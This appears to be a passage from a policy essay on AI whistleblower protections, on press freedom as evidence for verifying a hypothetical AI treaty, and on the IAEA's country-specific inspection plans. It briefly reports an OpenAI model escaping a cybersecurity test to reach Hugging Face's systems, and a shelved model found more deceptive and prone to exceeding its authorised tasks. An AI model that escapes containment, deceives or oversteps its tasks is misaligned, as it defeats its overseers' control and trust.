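An engineer in San Francisco who discovered an undeclared data center could phone a reporter, but an engineer in Hangzhou could not safely do so. The case for openness depends on insiders in places like San Francisco actually talking and on someone publishing what they say. For a long time, American law did little to encourage AI workers to speak out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

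### Who may report what, and to whom

By late 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that protect people who report on AI companies, and the US Congress was considering another.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | What they may report | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | All employees for legal violations; only those who handle serious safety risks for other dangers | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company |
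| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies and, under conditions, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; neglect of a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the employer |

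SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a developer now breaks state law if it misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risks or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and that any employee may report these violations. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Courts may have to decide whether that covers much of a company's staff or only its safety team. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour.

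SB 53 also requires the danger to be a catastrophic risk, which the text published by FindLaw defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) asks whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand, and finds the answer unclear. The employee would have needed good reason to think that such an escape could cause harm on the scale the law specifies.

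A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer. A lawsuit is a greater threat because once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway, according to the provisions reproduced by FindLaw. This burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part and gave another reason, which she denies.

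SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Many insiders would report internally first. About 75 percent of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had done so, according to a figure cited by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. An internal report might persuade a company to stop a violation, but a foreign government would then probably never learn of the violation.

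European protection is broader. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation in their own jobs. It has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, only since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025, when confidentiality was the main safeguard.

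The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people professionally connected to a provider can send documents and answer questions anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the EU AI Office's two other channels, for complaints by the public and by companies that build on someone else's model, require names. Since August the office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

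The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several of the gaps in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would cover contractors, set no minimum number of deaths, and give workers who lost their jobs for reporting the right to return with double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill but only a committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the amendment had not yet become law.

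### Reporting to a foreign government or an inspectorate

None of these laws names a foreign government or an international inspectorate as a protected recipient. SB 53 is vague even about American recipients. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the law does not specify whether it means California's attorney general or the U.S. attorney general, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The Senate bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying that the agency must be American. A lawyer could argue that a treaty inspectorate qualifies, but few engineers would risk their careers on that argument.

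The bill would open an indirect route, though. It protects reports to any member of Congress, and the Constitution shields members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this immunity to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Scheidemann relied on similar immunity in 1926 when he described the German army's dealings with Russia. Foreign governments can read what a politician says in public, but only if a politician is willing to say it.

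Europe has come closest to the reporting system that Clark and Sohn proposed. A Portuguese civil servant can report a ministry's breach of EU environmental law to an EU body in Brussels, and Portugal is not allowed to punish the civil servant for doing so. The arrangement works because EU members have already accepted common laws and a common court, which the United States and China have not.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Usually a person must report to the authorities first, and is protected in going public only if they don't take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. But a person can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or that reporting to an authority would be useless because it is involved in the breach. The second exception would fit a case in which a government itself was breaking an AI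 agreement. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

American engineers can also use the AI Office's inbox to report an American employer that sells models in Europe, but they have no clear guarantee of keeping their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises them that they may qualify for SEC protection but should consult a lawyer first. The AI Office would be the wrong place to report many treaty violations, because its rules for models apply to those that companies offer in Europe. A model trained in secret and never sold there would probably fall outside those rules.

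An AI treaty could change part of this through ordinary legislation. California's general whistleblower law and the Senate bill both protect reports of illegal acts. If Congress wrote the treaty's limits into federal law, the bill would protect a report to an American agency about a hidden cluster. Protecting reports to foreign inspectors would require another clause, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

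Until then, most legal protection in the West covers informants who report to their own authorities. Chinese workers who report a company to a ministry are in a similar position. If a government is the violator, the advantage of an open society lies mainly in its press, courts and opposition parties.

### When the work is classified

These protections weaken if a government runs the project. SB 53 excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so it would not cover giving classified defence information to someone not entitled to it, which is a crime. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. Modern law on secret government work is therefore closer to the Weimar treason trials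 than to the duty to report that Bohn wanted.

American intelligence staff can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to committees in Congress. This might stop a violation, but the other side would not learn of the violation this way.

The history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, suggests that classification can delay disclosure for years. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency began monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants. *The New York Times* learned of this but held the story for about a year at the government's request before publishing it in December 2005. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many documents about other secret programs. He has lived in Russia since then and faces espionage charges in the United States.

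The warrantless monitoring stayed secret for about four years, roughly as long as the CIA's germ bomb project. A free press exposed both, but several generations of AI models could be trained in four years. Unlike the usual defector, Snowden exposed an open state's secrets and found refuge in a closed one.

### What the public learned from the press

Former staff and reporters exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. That May, the news site Vox reported that the agreements barred people who signed from even acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI backed down after the coverage. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law had offered "scant protection".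 Without the press, the public would probably have learned little about the agreements, because the people who knew most about them were barred from discussing them.

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, from both the company and the press. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more specifically that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

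Without reporters, outsiders might have noticed only that a new model had not appeared. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model's features and risks before they deploy it, so a model that stays in the laboratory needs no report. This gap would matter for an agreement that limited training, because a company could train a prohibited model and use it internally for months.

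In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5 they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings. They might have described their discoveries without press coverage, but neither they nor the NSA had much reason to publicise the request.

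The disclosure of the NSA's request comes closest to what a treaty verifier would want to know, because it concerns an intelligence agency's influence over AI research. But none of the disclosures revealed a hidden data center or a secret training run, and all concerned work at private companies. Kokotajlo risked losing a great deal of money but not going to prison. The disclosures are good evidence that embarrassing facts about American AI companies reach the press, but much weaker evidence that facts about a classified project would.

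### How an open society can become less open

Governments can make reporting harder without closing a newspaper. In September 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that reporters covering the Pentagon would have to pledge not to publish information the administration had not authorised, or risk losing their access. Most large news organisations gave up their passes the following month. *Pentagon's War on Journalism Is One More Way to Hide Costs* (Schumann, 2025) explains what an arms control group learns from independent reporters, for example that the government had dismissed nuclear weapons operators in early 2025 and that a new long-range missile was far enough over budget to trigger a mandatory review. Reporters without passes can still publish such stories, but they have fewer chances to meet officials who might give them the information.

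Companies can restrict information through contracts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites allegations that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from reporting. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities. It does not clearly stop a company from forbidding those employees to talk to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements.

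A secret state project would have a larger effect. If each person had a 1 percent chance of disclosing the work in a given year, a team the size of GPT-5's would almost certainly produce a disclosure within that year. If the government moved the work to a hypothetical team of 20 cleared people, the chance would fall to 18 percent, even if the country's newspapers and courts stayed as free as before. The threat of prison would probably reduce it further. The NSA reportedly requested a small team to work with it on cryptography, which would be a step in that direction.

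### What a closed rival learns from an open one

Some Americans may worry that this openness helps China more than it helps the United States. Chinese analysts can read the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish, along with building permits, court filings and newspapers. They learned from the report about the NSA that American AI companies had found cryptographic weaknesses serious enough to concern an intelligence agency. A Chinese engineer who gave a foreigner comparable information could face prosecution under state secrets law.

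Under an AI agreement, American violations would be more likely to become public than Chinese ones, so the agreement would in practice bind the United States more tightly. A government that expected this might refuse to sign, or might classify more of its own research to offset the disadvantage.

But exposure also makes American promises easier to believe. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing lowered the estimated chance of a hidden data center from 20 percent to about 6 percent in an open country and about 11 percent in a closed one. Suppose each government would sign only if it put that chance below 10 percent for the other country. China would then accept the American promise, but the United States would reject the Chinese one. To bring the American estimate down to 6 percent as well, inspectors and instruments in China would need to be good enough to miss a hidden site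 only about a quarter of the time, instead of half. China would have to choose between admitting more inspection and losing the agreement, which could be painful if Coe and Vaynman are right that inspections are more dangerous for closed states.

Openness makes a state's denials more credible only if leaks are fairly common. The lack of reported violations in American newspapers is reassuring only if they would probably have reported one, and every embarrassing story they publish about OpenAI is some evidence that they would. A government that suppressed such stories would keep more secrets, but other governments would have less reason to believe its denials.

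The rival also has to judge correctly what a lack of press reports means. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American newspaper might hold back a story about a secret AI project, as *The New York Times* once did with a story about the NSA. They might therefore demand inspections in the United States as well, and pointing to the country's free press would not be a sufficient answer.

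How much a leak harms an open state depends on what it reveals. A verifier needs to know whether a company has trained a prohibited model, but not how its permitted models work. Inspection rules can separate the two kinds of information, as the scanner at Votkinsk did for missiles. Reporters and former employees have no obligation to keep them separate, so an open state that relies on them to prove its compliance will also give away some secrets the agreement doesn't require it to share.

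## Whether an inspection agency may take a country's openness into account

An open state whose press reveals its secrets might expect something in return, such as fewer inspections. To grant this, an agency checking an AI agreement would have to decide which of its members were open. No such agency exists, but the IAEA has faced a similar problem. Since the 1990s it has moved from inspecting all facilities of the same type in the same way to making a separate plan for each country, an approach it calls the state-level concept.

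### From a checklist to a plan for each country

For years IAEA inspectors worked from a checklist called the Safeguards Criteria, which set out how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility, whatever country it was in. If someone removed separated plutonium, inspectors were supposed to find out within a month. They had three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that would need enriching before it could be used in a bomb. Inspections were meant to have a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. The checklist was based on the assumption that every state might have all the skills needed to build a bomb.

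The IAEA explains in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) that it changed its approach partly because Iraq had shown that inspectors could concentrate on declared sites and miss a weapons program elsewhere. The agency's workload was also growing faster than its budget. Over about five years, it had taken on 14 percent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

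To make a plan, the agency's analysts list every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a bomb. A country whose only nuclear facility is a reactor could take used fuel from it and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. Inspectors would therefore count the fuel, and might also take dust samples at research institutes and read what the country's scientists publish. The analysts make no judgment about what the country's leaders intend.

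The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a more standardised version. Experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times. Analysts use it to estimate whether each route to a bomb would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors focus more on shorter routes and more sensitive materials. Two identical reactors in different countries could therefore be inspected differently if one country could build a plutonium plant in a year and the other would need six years.

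Countries can also earn lighter inspections, but the agency must first reach a "broader conclusion" that it has found no sign of diverted material or undeclared nuclear work. This usually takes four to ten years (Mayhew 2021, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*), and the agency must renew the conclusion every year. The IAEA reported reaching it for 75 countries for 2024.

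The newest version of the method has changed the number of visits only slightly. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 countries, all of which already had the broader conclusion. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose a little.

### Russia's objections

The agency had been making country-specific plans since 2001, starting with Australia, and few governments objected. In 2010 the head of its safeguards department, Herman Nackaerts, called in a speech for more use of these plans, which made an existing practice sound new. In 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations, relying largely on American intelligence. At a board meeting in June 2012, several governments began to question the whole concept of country-specific plans, and that September Russia accused the agency's staff of making decisions "behind closed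 doors".

Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, reported that Russia wanted a list of the factors the agency would use to distinguish between countries, and feared that the agency's judgments would be subjective. Russia also complained of double standards, because the agency had treated South Korea's secret enrichment more leniently than Iran's. Most of the people Hibbs spoke to thought the real cause of Russia's objections was its quarrel with the West. Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union defended the concept.

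Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, set out the objections most fully in a speech to an IAEA symposium in October 2014, reprinted by Arms Control Law as *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014). He praised the old checklist because it treated states with the same obligations alike "regardless of their affiliation or political system". He feared that individual plans could be used to pressure some countries and reward others for political loyalty.

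The agency's defenders answered that inspecting every country in the same way wastes effort. Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* presents the state-level concept as the next logical step in improving safeguards. The IAEA argued that a separate plan for each country would avoid visits that achieved nothing, and promised not to shift inspections from one group of countries to another.

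Russia's position was partly self-interested. Hibbs (2014) points out in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia had given the agency information about other countries, including South Africa's weapons work. The agency had also shown some independence from the United States by rejecting false American information about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Whatever Russia's motives, Berdennikov was right that if the staff alone decide which information to believe, a government that suspects bias has no way to check.

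As a remedy, Ambassador Berdennikov wanted inspectors to disclose the origin of any information they had not gathered themselves and to defend it before the board, even if it came from a private individual. At an AI agency, this rule would help a government answer a false accusation, but the government would also learn which engineer had supplied the information.

After a year of consultations, the agency gave its members an explanation of more than sixty pages in August 2014. The agency promised that individual plans would create no new rights or obligations, and that measuring nuclear material would remain the core of its work. The next month, its members agreed by consensus that any new measures on a country's territory would require that country's agreement on the practical arrangements. Disagreement continued. Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had been growing further apart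 on safeguards for about a decade. The European Union still supports the concept, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

### The six factors

The IAEA published what it called an exhaustive list of the factors it may use to treat countries differently.

| Factor | Examples of what the agency considers |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and latest conclusion | Whether the country has earned the broader conclusion |
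| Nuclear industry and related technical capabilities | Reactors, research, ability to enrich uranium |
| National or regional system for tracking nuclear material | Quality of its records, whether it inspects facilities itself |
| Whether the agency can use certain methods there | Remote cameras, unannounced visits |
| Cooperation with the agency | Prompt reports, access, answers to questions |
| The agency's experience in the country | Power cuts, late samples, unresolved discrepancies |

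The IAEA's list of factors does not include press freedom, civil society or the political system, and the agency says the factors exclude "political or other extraneous considerations".

Openness can still have an indirect effect, because the agency also reads scientific papers, trade journals, regulators' reports and other public sources. A country that publishes a lot gives analysts more to check, which can reassure them or raise awkward questions. For example, public information led the agency to ask about South Korea's old enrichment experiment. But the list does not include having newspapers that publish little as a reason to inspect a country more often.

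### Cooperation with inspectors and openness at home

The fifth factor comes closest to openness, but it concerns only how a government treats the agency. The IAEA considers whether the government sends complete reports on time, lets inspectors in, answers their questions, accepts the people the agency appoints and gives them visas, and respects their legal immunities. Mayhew argues that much of this can be measured with time stamps, which show when a report arrived or how long a visa took.

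A closed state can do all these things. Cuba and Uzbekistan allowed hardly any independent journalism, but both were among the 53 countries that had individual plans in 2014. They had also earned the broader conclusion, as Germany and Canada had. An open state can also fail to cooperate, as South Korea did when it twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre.

Berdennikov nevertheless called both this factor and the agency's experience in a country subjective. Mayhew thinks the time stamps resolve the complaint. They mostly do, but someone still has to decide how many extra visits a late report should lead to. If governments can argue for years about a factor based on dates and visas, they would argue far more about whether a country's press is free.

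### Two states with the same data centers

An AI agency could make openness a condition of membership, use it to set the number of inspections, or ignore it and give every member the same duties. Suppose two states have identical data centers and chips, but only one has a free press. As in the earlier example, before any evidence comes in, each state has a 20 percent chance of having a hidden data center. If there is one, workers and reporters would fail to expose it half the time in the open state and 95 percent of the time in the closed one.

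Suppose also that satellites and other outside instruments would miss the site 80 percent of the time on their own, and that adding ten inspections a year of suspicious places would cut this to 50 percent. If each inspection has the same independent chance of finding the site, 24 a year would cut it to about 26 percent. These numbers are invented. The table shows how likely each state is to have a hidden site after a year in which nobody finds one.

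| Rule | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Openness is a condition of entry | 10 inspections, 6% | No inspections, 16% |
| Openness sets the number of inspections | 10 inspections, 6% | 24 inspections, 6% |
| Openness is ignored, few inspections | 10 inspections, 6% | 10 inspections, 11% |
| Openness is ignored, many inspections | 24 inspections, 3% | 24 inspections, 6% |

The calculation flatters inspectors, because extra visits achieve little if they have no idea where to look.

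### Openness as a condition of entry

The best argument for admitting only open states is that inspectors cannot create a free press after a country has joined. A government that allowed a free press in order to join would give the other members a source of evidence it could not easily control. The European Union similarly requires candidates to have stable democratic institutions. But the EU can offer candidates money and a large market, whereas an AI agency would mainly limit what they could build.

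This rule would also leave the states that most need checking unwatched. In the example, the suspicion about the closed state is 16 percent if the agency excludes it and 11 percent if it joins and receives ordinary inspections. In practice the difference would be greater, because a state outside the agreement could build the forbidden data center openly. Its rivals would then have little reason to keep to their own limits. If China failed the test, the United States would probably not accept the limits either.

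A rule admitting only open countries would have made the INF Treaty impossible and kept North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could take dust samples in North Korea only because the country had joined that treaty. An entry test would also not cover members that became less open later, and expelling them would end inspections just when they were needed more.

### Openness as a reason for fewer inspections

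Adjusting the number of inspections to a country's openness makes the best use of a limited budget. In the example, it reduces suspicion of both states to 6 percent with 34 inspections, while equal treatment needs 48 to do at least as well. It would also give governments a reason to open up. Hibbs writes that governments and the IAEA have agreed in principle that transparent states should get fewer routine inspections, although transparency here means giving information to the agency.

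This rule is weak because it depends on figures that nobody can measure. The agency would have to tell a government, without proof, that its people would keep quiet 95 percent of the time. Russia's complaint about political judgments would then be justified. A closed state would also face more inspections, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a closed state than for an open one.

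The open state's figure is doubtful too. If its hidden data center were a classified military project, officials and workers might fail to expose it 80 percent of the time instead of half. The agency would then need 20 inspections to reach 6 percent, but it would make only ten because it had given the country credit for press freedom that might not extend to classified projects. The discount would therefore be hardest to justify for secret military projects, which a treaty partner would fear most.

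An agency could judge the records available to its inspectors instead of judging the regime. The IAEA already does this when it relies on a country's own nuclear inspectors after checking the quality of their work. An AI agency could make fewer visits where records of building permits, electricity bills and chip sales came from independent sources and agreed with its own measurements. A closed state could qualify for fewer visits by opening those records, without changing anything else. Poorer countries might still object, because some of them already complain that when the IAEA takes national systems for tracking nuclear material into account, it favours states that can afford good ones.

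### The same duties for every member

The remaining option is to ignore openness and require every member to give inspectors access, allow private interviews with AI workers and protect anyone who reports a violation. The main advantage is that the agency can check whether a government meets these duties by observing what it does, but cannot check a judgment that a country is "closed" in the same way. For example, it can record whether an engineer came to an interview alone, and ask to see the same engineer again six months later.

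Suppose the agency interviews 40 engineers, and four of them lose their jobs within a year. If 1 percent of comparable engineers usually lose their jobs in a year, the chance of four or more dismissals by coincidence is less than one in a thousand. The agency could then demand an explanation without deciding whether the country was a dictatorship. But it would need employment records it could trust, and the government might punish people in less visible ways, such as by denying a relative permission to travel.

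The test works only if people risk talking. If everyone is too frightened to report anything, the agency will find no mistreated informants, and the government will appear to have kept its promise. Inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview scientists in private in 2003, but most of the scientists they approached wanted a witness or a tape recorder. The same duties can therefore produce much less evidence in a closed country than in an open one. Even if protection persuaded some people in the closed state to speak, and the chance that they would fail to expose a hidden site fell from 95 percent to 80, ten inspections would still leave the suspicion at 9 percent.

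Whether an agency may consider a country's openness matters more for AI than for nuclear inspections. The IAEA can ignore a country's press partly because nuclear work leaves material that inspectors can measure. An AI agency would have less physical evidence and would rely more on information from people.

The agency could increase inspections for any member that obstructed interviews or punished informants, much as the IAEA takes cooperation into account. A closed state that kept every promise would then face no more inspections than an open one, even though its people might still be afraid to talk. To bring the suspicion about that state down to 6 percent, the agency would have to inspect every member 24 times, 14 more than the open state needed. The open state might resent the extra inspections, but they would help to reveal a classified project that its newspapers had missed.
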